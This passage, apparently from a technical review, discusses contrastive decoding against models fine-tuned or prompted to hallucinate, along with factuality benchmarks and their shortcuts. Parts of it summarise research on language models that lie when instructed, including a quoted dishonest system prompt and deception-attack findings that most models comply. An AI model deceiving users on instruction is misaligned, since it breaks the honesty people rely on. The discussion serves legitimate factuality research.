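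A second kind of shortcut is harder to dismiss because it lies in the wording of each answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers in the revised TruthfulQA, such as the number of words, negations and hedges. Without the questions, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful feature was negation, which opens 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones, according to the paper's project page. Part of this difference is natural in a test about misconceptions, since the right reply to a myth is often "No". A language model trained on the answers alone reached 83%, a result that Namjoo and colleagues cite from the work behind *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). That paper recommends having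 models write their own answers and using another model to compare them with a reference answer.

The main model in ICD never trains on TruthfulQA's answers, so it can't learn these cues as a classifier does, but the induced model could still introduce them. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the induced model on 10,000 false answers from HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and correct responses. Namjoo and colleagues found that HaluEval's question-answering part has an even stronger stylistic bias, with false answers averaging 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. If few of the false answers begin with "No", the induced model will probably assign such openings a low probability, and subtracting its predictions will favour them. On TruthfulQA that would mostly favour true answers. Length might have the opposite effect, since TruthfulQA's true answers are slightly longer than its false ones.

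Namjoo and colleagues also released a subset of 476 question pairs, chosen so that the classifier's accuracy drops to 52.2%. The subset ranks 14 open-weight models in nearly the same order as the full set. Running ICD on it would take little compute and would show how much of ICD's gain remains, but the subset appeared only in September 2026, after the main papers on induced models.

Contamination is another concern. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on its questions and answers, and its creators acknowledge that developers may use it as a target. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports a suspicion that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was contaminated on that newer benchmark. Contamination matters less when the same main model is run with and without contrast, because any leaked answers help both runs, than in comparisons between models, such as the claim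 by Zhang and colleagues that ICD brings Llama-2-7B-Chat level with ChatGPT on TruthfulQA.

FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, but a claim without support there isn't necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from the search-based system PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven were marked that way because the relevant pages didn't mention something they presumably would have mentioned if it were true, five were subjective, and three were mistakes by the annotators. The score also depends on how the text is split into claims, because every claim has the same weight. A splitter that turns "American actor" into "was American", "was an actor" and "had a career" adds a claim that is easy to get right. In the human evaluation, annotators could correct the splits that InstructGPT proposed, but the automatic version has no such check. *OpenFActScore* (2025),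 an open-source implementation, keeps the equal weighting. An automatic checker with a low average error also may not be equally accurate for every decoding method, since errors that cancel out on ordinary text might not cancel out on text with an altered style.

### Newer tests and current scores

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) described TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, meaning leading models scored too high for the tests to be informative. It introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50% on it at the time. Some of SimpleQA's reference answers turned out to be wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned set of 1,000 questions that models answer without tools. Google DeepMind (2025) reported scores on this set of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

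How often a model declines to answer can also distort these scores. When Epoch AI gave models only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction not to abstain. With this instruction, the scores better measure how much models can recall, but they are less useful for judging whether models decline questions they would otherwise get wrong.

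AA-Omniscience takes the other approach and penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics with the help of an automated question generator, and told each model to answer only if confident. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions)

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and declining costs nothing. They also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 was right on 39% of the questions, the joint highest accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points despite an accuracy of 36%. The formula has an obvious weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model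 that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

Scores have risen considerably since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its score implies about 59% right and under 5% wrong. It leads with fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 because it rarely guesses. Scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average, which is some evidence against contamination. GPT-6 Astra led the previous version with 44, but scores on the two versions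 aren't comparable.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes Google's FACTS suite, which averages scores from tests of recall from memory, use of search, questions about images, and faithfulness to a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch in December 2025 with 68.8%. Answers to the recall questions must appear in Wikipedia, so that they are likely to be in the models' training data. The suite also reports accuracy on only the questions a model attempts. GPT-5, for example, declined 13% of questions and answered 55.7% of all questions correctly, or 64.3% of those it attempted, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

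No published work appears to have tested contrast with an induced model on SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience or FACTS. Sheng and colleagues used TruthfulQA, FACTOR, TriviaQA and Natural Questions in 2025, and Guo and colleagues still used only TruthfulQA and FActScore in January 2026. AA-Omniscience, whose question set is partly public, would be especially informative because the method might change how often the main model declines to answer. An induced model trained only on confident fabrications should assign a low probability to "I'm not certain", so subtracting its predictions might make the main model decline more often. The score would rise when declining replaced a wrong answer and fall when it replaced a right one.

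## Fine-tuning a model to hallucinate

Zhang and colleagues built their main induced model by ordinary fine-tuning on false text. The method raised TruthfulQA scores substantially and the precision of biographies slightly.

### The recipe

The false text has to read like normal text, or the subtraction would penalise bad writing as well as false claims. Zhang and colleagues therefore used text that ChatGPT had produced by altering the facts in true samples. Their example is the sentence that the ACL conference of 2024 will take place in Bangkok. Changing the city to Singapore or the year to 2023 makes the sentence false but keeps the grammar, the topic and most of the words the same.

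For TruthfulQA, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 question-answer pairs with false answers from HaluEval, whose creators had made them in this way. HaluEval has 30,000 such samples, covering question answering, dialogue and summarisation. Zhang and colleagues found no ten-word sequence that appears in both HaluEval and TruthfulQA, so the induced model probably didn't learn the test's myths directly from this data.

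The false biographies came from ChatGPT, which rewrote 3,500 true ones from Wikipedia. It was instructed to change every fact, including dates, occupations, relationships and places, but to keep the same person as the subject.

Training uses the standard objective, which raises the probability of the target text given the prompt, but here the target text is false. The LoRA corrections apply to three of the weight matrices in each attention layer, which carries information from one position in the text to another. Training on the HaluEval pairs took five passes in batches of 256, or about 200 updates. Training on the biographies took 15 passes in batches of 32, or about 1,650 updates, at a learning rate 50 times lower.

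According to the paper's list of settings, the induced model starts from Llama-2-7B-Base, while the main model is Llama-2-7B-Chat. Meta's base model has only had pretraining, whereas its chat model has had further training to answer helpfully and honestly. ICD's formula describes the induced model as the original model plus a correction, which suggests that both start from the same weights. In fact, the induced and main models differ in all of the chat training as well as in the false answers, and the subtraction amplifies both differences. Subtracting the base model without any fine-tuning already raised MC1 to 41.79, about half of ICD's full gain. The mismatch also weakens one argument for LoRA, because the chat model and a correction trained on the base model can't share one set of weights.

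### Results on TruthfulQA

Zhang and colleagues first published their results in December 2023, and all the models they tested are now several generations old. The table gives their multiple-choice scores.

| Main model | Decoding | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | greedy | 37.62 | 54.60 | 28.12 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI | 37.01 | 54.66 | 27.82 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | DoLa | 32.97 | 60.84 | 29.50 |
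| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ICD, 1.3B induced model | 43.01 | 65.57 | 38.20 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ICD, 7B induced model | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | greedy | 37.75 | 55.67 | 28.16 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | contrast with 7B chat model | 28.15 | 54.87 | 29.75 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | ICD, 7B induced model | 48.47 | 73.47 | 46.04 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | greedy | 37.70 | 58.99 | 29.79 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | contrast with 7B chat model | 33.66 | 59.97 | 33.07 |
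| Llama-2-70B-Chat | ICD, 7B induced model | 51.04 | 75.01 | 46.54 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | greedy | 34.93 | 52.14 | 27.19 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | ICD | 45.75 | 65.51 | 39.67 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | greedy | 39.09 | 55.80 | 28.25 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ICD | 58.53 | 74.73 | 50.38 |

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 8.7-point gain in MC1 means the model ranked the best answer first on about 71 more of the 817 questions. (The paper's text gives the gain in MC2 as 14.18 points, but its scores differ by 14.48.) Inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts a model's internal activations in directions associated with truthful answers, left all three scores almost unchanged. DoLa and contrast with a smaller chat model lowered MC1. ICD was the only kind of contrast in the table that raised all three scores for every model.

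The three Llama 2 chat models started with nearly the same MC1, but the larger ones gained more from ICD, 10.7 points for the 13B model and 13.3 for the 70B. This is plausibly because the larger models have more correct information for the contrast to bring out. The induced model always had 7 billion parameters, so subtracting its predictions from a larger model's also rewarded differences due to size. Size alone can't explain the gains, because subtracting the ordinary 7B chat model's predictions from those of the 13B and 70B models lowered MC1.

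The induced model can also be smaller than the main one. Using a fine-tuned ShearedLLaMA, a 1.3B-parameter relative of Llama 2, as the induced model gave about 60% of the MC1 gain achieved with the 7B induced model. Close resemblance between the two models seems to help but isn't essential.

Mistral-7B-Instruct gained the most, 19.4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ICD helps stronger models more, since Mistral and Baichuan2 both ranked above Llama 2 on general benchmarks. Three model families are thin evidence for this, and Baichuan2 had the lowest TruthfulQA scores of the three without ICD.

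They also compared the results with ChatGPT and GPT-4, which scored about 47 and 59 in MC1 at the time. Llama-2-7B-Chat with ICD roughly matched ChatGPT, and Mistral with ICD roughly matched GPT-4. We can infer little from this about how ICD would compare with current models. However, small models' scores without ICD have not risen much on this test. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) reports an MC2 of 58.2 for the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a 2025 model, only a few points above Llama-2-7B-Chat without ICD. The two papers may have used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

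### Results on biographies

The gain was much smaller when the model wrote its own text. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat for biographies of 500 people, ICD raised the model's factual precision from 63.8% to 66.3%.

The model didn't achieve this by writing less. It wrote biographies for slightly fewer of the people requested (36.1%, down from 37.5%), but the average number of claims per biography rose from 45.7 to 46.6. Per 100 people requested, supported claims rose from about 1,090 to 1,115 and unsupported ones fell from about 620 to 570. So the main effect was to remove about one in twelve unsupported claims. Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error, and with only about 180 biographies in each average, a difference of 2.5 points could be partly due to chance.

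GPT-4 also compared biographies of 80 people generated with ICD and with greedy decoding. It judged the ICD version more factual for 32 people and the greedy version for 17, with 31 ties. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. GPT-4 had no reference text to check against, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

The other methods did worse. ITI and DoLa lowered the 7B model's precision to 62.4% and 61.3%. Subtracting the 7B chat model from the 70B model lowered precision from 64.4% to 60.3%, though the 70B model then wrote biographies for more people. Subtracting it from the 13B model raised precision by one point, to 53.5%, which contradicts the paper's statement that none of these methods improved the score.

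Zhang and colleagues point out that the 7B model with ICD had higher precision than the 70B model without it (66.3% vs. 64.4%). But the 70B model wrote biographies for half of the people, compared with 36% for the smaller model, and by the same rough count it produced about 1,390 supported claims per 100 people, a quarter more than the smaller model. Its precision may be lower because it attempted more obscure people.

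Reversing the contrast, which made Llama-2-7B-Chat invent a life for Vasily Chuikov, also changed the style of the biography. With greedy decoding and with ICD, the biography opens with a chatty "Of course!", but with the contrast reversed it starts with Chuikov's birth in a "small Russian village" and goes on to his childhood nickname, "Professor". Although this is only one example, it suggests that the two models differ in tone as well as in facts, as one would expect when the induced model starts from the base version.

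### What determines the size of the gain

Zhang and colleagues varied the training data for the induced model and measured the effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat's TruthfulQA scores.

| Data for the induced model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 37.62 | 54.60 | 28.12 |
| 294 real errors | 39.22 | 59.27 | 33.11 |
| 1,000 synthetic false answers | 39.12 | 57.61 | 30.68 |
| 10,000 synthetic false answers | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 |
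| Synthetic false dialogue replies | 46.20 | 64.81 | 37.20 |
| Synthetic false summaries | 45.22 | 63.67 | 36.33 |

The amount of data had the largest effect. With 1,000 false answers, MC1 rose by only 1.5 points, compared with 8.7 points for 10,000. Tests with 3,000 and 5,000 fitted the same trend, and Zhang and colleagues expect more data to help further. But more data also meant more training updates. If they used the same settings throughout, 1,000 samples gave about 20 updates, a tenth of the number for 10,000. A model trained for longer on the smaller set might have done better, so the results don't show how many different false answers the method needs.

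Subtracting a model fine-tuned on 1,000 samples of false answers also did worse than subtracting the untouched base model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved the contrast only when it used more samples.

To obtain real errors, Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles, asked Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer them, and paid people to check the answers. The checkers marked 294 as hallucinated. Training on these 294 gave almost the same MC1 score as training on 1,000 synthetic falsehoods (the difference is less than one question) and somewhat higher MC2 and MC3 scores. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that real errors may be more effective per sample.

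Training the induced model on the chat model's own errors should help, since they are the best available examples of the false answers it is meant to favour. Any benefit could also come from style. The errors are in the chat model's own words, so an induced model trained on them may write more like the chat model, and more of the stylistic difference would then cancel in the subtraction. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training one induced model on the chat model's wrong answers and another on its right answers.

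The task format mattered surprisingly little for MC1. False dialogue replies scored within one question of false answers, and false summaries were only about a point behind. Matching the format of the test helped more with MC2 and MC3, where question-answer pairs were 4 to 5 points ahead. A false summary misreports a document and has nothing to do with popular misconceptions, so the induced model must have learned something fairly general. This could be a tendency to say false things, as the persona hypothesis would predict, or something that has little to do with truth, such as a change in style.

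### Training on true biographies instead

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,500 factual biographies from Wikipedia instead of using the contrast, its precision fell sharply.

| Model | Share of people with a biography | Claims per biography | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% |
| After tuning on true biographies | 99.5% | 29.5 | 28.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Base, untouched | 100% | 28.6 | 23.6% |

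Their main explanation is behaviour cloning, an idea they take from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In every training example, a request for a biography gets a confident answer, whether or not the model has any information about that person. The model learns to copy this behaviour instead of declining to answer. The jump in the response rate from 37.5% to 99.5% fits this explanation well.

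It is less clear how much damage the training did. Zhang and colleagues present the result as a fine-tuned chat model, but the only settings they list for biographies start from the base model. If they used those settings here too, the result should be compared with the untouched base model, which already wrote a biography for everyone. In that case, training on true biographies raised precision by 5 points, and the apparent collapse comes from leaving out the chat training. If they did start from the chat model, the tuning undid most of what the chat training had achieved.

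Answering for more people also doesn't easily account for the whole drop. If the tuned model had kept the chat model's precision of 63.8% on the people the chat model was willing to write about, its precision on everyone else would have to be only about 7% to bring the average down to 28.7%. ChatGPT reached 16% even on the most obscure people in the tests by Min and colleagues. So the tuned model probably got worse on familiar people as well. For example, the chat model gave the correct year of death for Chuikov, 1982, and the tuned model changed it to 1967.

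### Later tests of the explanation

Several later studies examined the effects of fine-tuning a model on data containing facts it hasn't learned. They broadly support the behaviour cloning explanation, but they also suggest that the model forgets facts it had already learned.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions using many prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size, with correct answers throughout but different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, they did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorised them, and its accuracy on other questions fell in proportion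 to the number of unknown facts in the set.

Replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented this. When half the data was unknown, accuracy with the original answers fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as training continued. With the replacements, accuracy stayed at 61.8% on the questions the model answered, although it answered fewer than 60% of all the questions. The damage therefore came from training the model to give answers it had no basis for, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

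In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and showed that when a model lacks an answer, it falls back on the kind of response it saw in training for questions it couldn't answer. In one experiment, the training set was multiple-choice, and the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The tuned model then tended to guess B or C on unfamiliar test questions, but still favoured the right answer on familiar ones. In another, they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model gave that answer increasingly often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model no longer distinguished between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

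Becker and colleagues ran the closest test of the biography result. They broke the training answers for Qwen 3 4B into separate claims and checked which of them the base model could recall consistently. Then they varied the share of known claims, keeping the prompts, the number of full answers (1,777) and the number of refusals (302) the same.

| Known claims in training | Refusals out of 500 biographies | Claims supported | Number of supported claims |
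|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Every training set contained the same number of refusals, but the model refused often only when it already knew all the claims in the full answers. This strongly supports behaviour cloning, because training on unfamiliar claims taught the model to answer regardless. Refusals nearly disappeared even when only half the claims were unfamiliar. The model that refused most had higher precision but gave the fewest supported claims. One other factor varied with the share of known claims, as training answers contained an average of 16.5 claims at 100% and 12.6 at 0%.

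Training a model on its own answers may not make it hallucinate less, because those answers contain hallucinations too, which the training may reinforce. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method based on the idea that a model's own answers should contain only facts it has already learned. When Becker and colleagues retested the method on biographies, 34.0% of claims had support, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

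Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, cite Zhang and colleagues for the behavioural explanation but argue that much of the damage comes from new facts interfering with stored facts about similar names. Learning that the invented place "Bergadena" is in Greece, for example, makes the model more likely to put Milan there too. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B invented facts about places, some with realistic names like Bergadena, which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes for names. A million facts about realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the same number about codes lowered it by at most 4. If the harm came simply from training the model to give answers that it has no basis for, both kinds should have done equal damage.

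This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model used to answer correctly. Their experiment therefore can't detect whether a model has stopped declining to answer. Both effects could have lowered the precision of the biographies. Behaviour cloning would explain the new biographies of people whom the chat model declined to write about, and interference could explain errors such as Chuikov's year of death.

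### What the induced model probably learns

In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, a model learned only 1% of the new facts when they trained just the attention layers, compared with 95% when they trained all the weights. (According to an appendix, however, they fully prevented forgetting only when they trained a single matrix in each attention layer.) ICD's corrections also apply only to attention layers. If Llama 2 behaves similarly, the induced model may have memorised few of the 10,000 false answers and mostly learned a general tendency to give answers like them. That would explain how it could help on TruthfulQA, whose myths aren't in the training data.

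A general tendency to hallucinate has drawbacks too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that after a model learns new facts, the names in the answers it learned become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If training on false answers has the same effect, the subtraction would penalise the names in those answers even where they are correct.

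But false facts may not behave like unfamiliar true ones. Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts partly for this reason. The claim that Barack Obama was born in London contradicts something a model has already learned, whereas a true but unfamiliar fact adds something new. The falsified biographies used for ICD probably do both. They contradict stored facts about famous people, but for obscure people they mostly add unfamiliar detail that the model cannot recognise as false.

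True and false biographies of obscure people should teach the model, in much the same way, to write confident biographies without the information to support them. This suggests that an induced model might not need false text. Guo and colleagues later trained their induced model on factual datasets by changing the training objective.

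## Prompting a model to be untruthful or careless

An induced model doesn't need any training. The same model can run twice on the same question, once with its normal system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and once with instructions to be untruthful. Researchers had already tried this approach against toxic language. The subtraction works as before, with *q* coming from the second run, and each token still takes two computations. Because both runs use the same weights, this version avoids the mismatch between chat and base models in ICD's main experiment, and any difference between *p* and *q* comes from the prompts.

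### ICD's dishonest system prompt

Zhang and colleagues made their induced prompt by editing a few phrases of Llama 2's standard system prompt. They changed the description of the assistant from helpful, respectful and honest to "respectful but not honest". Where the original tells the model to explain what is wrong with a senseless question, the edited version tells it to give an incorrect answer. It also tells the model to share as much false information as possible when it doesn't have the answer. After the question, they added a reminder to fabricate, saying this was "very important to my career!!!" They left the instructions about helpfulness, safety and bias unchanged, so the effects of those instructions should mostly cancel in the subtraction.

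Prompting had much less effect than fine-tuning. MC1 rose from 37.62 to 37.87, or two more correct answers out of 817 questions, compared with about 71 more for the fine-tuned model. MC2 rose from 54.60 to 57.77 (the paper's text says 57.55) and MC3 from 28.12 to 33.94. The MC3 score is close to the 34.38 from subtracting the unmodified base model. Since MC3 rose so much more than MC1, subtracting the prompted model evidently promoted some true answers other than those marked best.

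Zhang and colleagues used TruthfulQA's official format, which puts six example questions with truthful answers before each question. The dishonest prompt presumably included these examples too, which may have weakened its instruction to fabricate. They tested the prompt only with Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, so its effect on biographies is unknown.

### Whether models lie when told to

Several studies have measured how well models follow instructions to lie, without subtracting the resulting predictions as ICD does. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) gave Llama-2-70B-Chat easy statements to label true or false. Its accuracy reached 95% or more with honest prompts and was often below 5% with the best lying prompts. But the same lying prompts tended to work poorly on the 7B and 13B chat models. ICD's weak result with a prompt may therefore be due more to Llama-2-7B-Chat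 than to prompting in general.

Even the 70B model needed careful prompting. When told to lie about a true statement, it tended to answer "False!" immediately, but when told to lie about a false one, it often began with filler such as "That's simple!" Campbell and colleagues fixed this by writing the start of the answer themselves. Contrastive decoding applies its subtraction one token at a time, so if the lying run also produces more filler, the subtraction penalises filler along with falsehood.

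In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on newer models. Their deceptive prompt described a dishonest assistant that must assess each statement incorrectly. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on simple affirmative statements and on CounterFact, a set of more varied factual claims.

| Model | Simple, neutral prompt | Simple, deceptive prompt | CounterFact, neutral prompt | CounterFact, deceptive prompt |
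|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3 | 10.3 | 74.9 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.2 | 60.2 | 88.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 96.1 | 49.4 | 70.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1 | 15.9 | 81.3 | 43.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94.0 | 59.8 | 67.3 | 57.3 |

On these figures, only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B clearly reversed their answers, although Long and colleagues write that all the models readily do so. Gemma 2 2B fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Its answers no longer tracked the truth in either direction, so subtracting its predictions would add mostly noise. Mistral 7B hardly changed. An earlier Mistral model of the same size got the largest gain from fine-tuned ICD, so a model that benefits from contrast with a version fine-tuned to hallucinate may still be bad at giving false answers when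 prompted to.

Models seem to refuse instructions to deceive less often than one might expect. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) reports that most models it tested followed such instructions, although Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 largely stopped doing so after the first answer.

That drop-off could matter when the model writes long texts. Both runs have to continue the text chosen by the combined score, which is mostly true if the method works, so the induced run can't build on its own lies. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), GPT-3.5 maintained its lies in more than 80% of follow-up questions, which suggests that an earlier lie in the conversation helps to sustain later ones. There appears to be no published test of whether a prompted model's dishonesty fades when the text so far is truthful. Fine-tuning may be more robust. In the same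 study, models instructed to lie did so often but not very reliably, while models fine-tuned to play an assistant that always lies did so very reliably, even on new questions.

### Lies that start from the truth

A prompted model might also tell lies so absurd that the main model would never produce them. The evidence is fairly reassuring, since the models in *How to Catch an AI Liar* gave a plausible answer, another company, when they lied about who developed Windows 95. But even plausible lies may differ from the errors the main model is likely to make.

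Some evidence suggests that a model prompted to lie first computes the true answer. Campbell and colleagues found that the internal activations of Llama-2-70B-Chat were similar under honest and lying prompts up to about layer 23, and pointed in opposite directions after that. Copying the outputs of 46 attention heads, small components of the attention layers, from the honest run into the lying one raised the lying run's accuracy on science facts from 4.4% to 83%. Long and colleagues also conclude that the factual signal survives a deceptive prompt. Their evidence is weaker because it comes from probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the model's answer from its activations, and information that a probe can read doesn't necessarily affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) returns to their set-up and states this caution in its title.

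This knowledge can help or hurt contrastive decoding, because a prompt to lie should lower the probability of whichever answer the model represents as true. The subtraction will then favour that answer, even if it is a myth. Suppose the main model gives a myth a probability of 0.5 and the truth 0.3, while the lying run gives them 0.2 and 0.4 (invented numbers). At β = 1, each answer's score is its first probability divided by its second, which is 2.5 for the myth and 0.75 for the truth. The contrast doubles the ratio of myth to truth, from about 1.7 to 3.3.

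TruthfulQA probably contains questions of both kinds for any given model, and gains on one kind could cancel losses on the other. This might partly explain why MC1 barely moved, but it is untested. One could test it by asking the model each question in several neutral ways to find out what it represents as true, then measuring the effect of the contrast separately for each kind.

### Pairing a factual prompt with a hallucination prompt

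Lv, Feng and Xie (2024), in *Improving Factuality by Contrastive Decoding with Factual and Hallucination Prompts*, changed the prompt in both runs. The main run gets instructions to be factual, and the induced run gets instructions to act as an "incorrect artificial intelligence" that gives wrong answers on purpose. With *p* from the first run and *q* from the second, the score is

log p − β log q

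with β = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 2 in ICD. They set the plausibility filter to 0.5, much stricter than the 0.1 that ICD uses for biographies, so the contrast has no effect once the top token has more than two thirds of the probability.

They tested the original LLaMA models of 2023, which had only been through pretraining. The table gives the results for the 7B model. The last three columns are human ratings, in percent, of answers the model wrote.

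| Decoding | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 19.0 | 33.7 | 15.2 | 26.6 | 98.7 | 25.9 |
| Factual prompt alone | 25.5 | 44.1 | 21.2 | 33.9 | 96.2 | 30.6 |
| Hallucination prompt alone | 18.6 | 33.1 | 15.2 | 14.1 | 98.6 | 13.3 |
| Contrast with a 1.3B model | 25.9 | 52.0 | 25.8 | 25.2 | 97.7 | 24.6 |
| Contrast between the two prompts | 30.2 | 53.6 | 27.0 | 38.9 | 93.1 | 32.4 |

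The factual prompt alone accounts for 6.5 of the 11.2 points gained in MC1, and the contrast adds the other 4.7. It isn't clear that induced falsehoods produced those 4.7 points, because on multiple choice the hallucination prompt alone scored almost the same as no prompt. The subtraction may mainly have amplified the effect of the factual prompt, much as context-aware decoding amplifies the effect of a document. Subtracting a run with no added prompt would test this, but Lv and colleagues don't report that comparison. The wording of the factual prompt evidently mattered more than the wording of the hallucination prompt. Replacing the factual prompt with a role-playing version lowered MC1 by 2.9 points, while replacing the hallucination prompt with a simpler one lowered it by only 0.2.

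When the model wrote its own answers, the hallucination prompt worked much better, cutting the share of true answers from 26.6% to 14.1%. So the prompt made the model write more falsehoods without making it rate the benchmark's falsehoods much higher, perhaps because the model made up different ones.

Contrast with a smaller model came close to the paired prompts on MC2 and MC3, but it lowered accuracy on FACTOR's Wikipedia passages from 58.6% to 48.7%, while the paired prompts raised it to 60.4%. With the three larger models, up to 65B parameters, the paired prompts scored slightly lower on the Wikipedia passages than the factual prompt alone, though they still helped on news passages.

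Across the four model sizes, the contrast raised MC1 by an average of 4.2 points, MC2 by 9.2 and MC3 by 5.8 compared with the factual prompt alone. The 6.4% improvement in the abstract is the average of these three. In written answers, the share that were true rose by 9.2 points, but the share that were informative fell by 8.2, and the share that were both rose by only 1.0. At 65B, the share that were both fell from 31.8% to 30.6%.

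Much of the gain in truthfulness therefore came from the model saying less, often by answering "I have no comment." Sometimes that was the right response. When asked who won the 2032 US presidential election, the model named Donald Trump with the factual prompt alone but declined to comment with the contrast. One would expect the model to decline more often when the induced run is instructed to give wrong answers. The contrast also corrected some answers, such as when the model changed its answer for the spiciest part of a chili pepper from the seeds to the pith.

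### Inputs that contain a false suggestion

A model can also go wrong because the user's question contains a falsehood. *DecoPrompt* (Xu and Ma, 2024) describes how false premises distract models that have the knowledge to answer correctly. *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Shangguan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "fawning hallucinations" for errors in which a model goes along with a false suggestion, a tendency usually called sycophancy. Its method, collaborative contrastive decoding, has the model rewrite the misleading question as a neutral one, runs both versions, and subtracts the predictions for the misleading question from those for the neutral one. The contrast strength again corresponds to β = 2 in ICD, and the filter is 0.2.

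In the TruthfulQA prompts, a false answer comes before each question. One example begins with the claim that eating watermelon seeds makes watermelons grow in your stomach. The table gives MC1 scores.

| Model | Original question | With false suggestion | With contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.63 | 27.78 | 39.90 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 37.33 | 29.62 | 41.98 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 52.14 | 40.14 | 57.52 |

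The contrast more than undid the damage, leaving all three models about 5 points above their scores on the original questions. ICD's dishonest prompt gained only a quarter of a point with the same 7B model. But the comparison favours the false suggestions, because they appear to come from the benchmark's own list of false answers. The induced run's prompt therefore contained one of the answers that the main model was supposed to reject, and the subtraction penalised that answer in particular. To get the same benefit on a new question, someone would have to know a likely wrong answer in advance.

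Shangguan and colleagues also asked models whether reviews were positive or negative, adding either a wrong opinion ("I'm pretty sure it's negative") or a leading question that cited invented details. On 2,000 Yelp reviews, three invented details lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 97.25% to 57.10%. Contrast raised it to 76.65%, but the neutral rewrite alone reached 75.55%, so the subtraction added only about 22 correct classifications. The rewrite probably kept some of the invented details, since accuracy stayed far below the original level.

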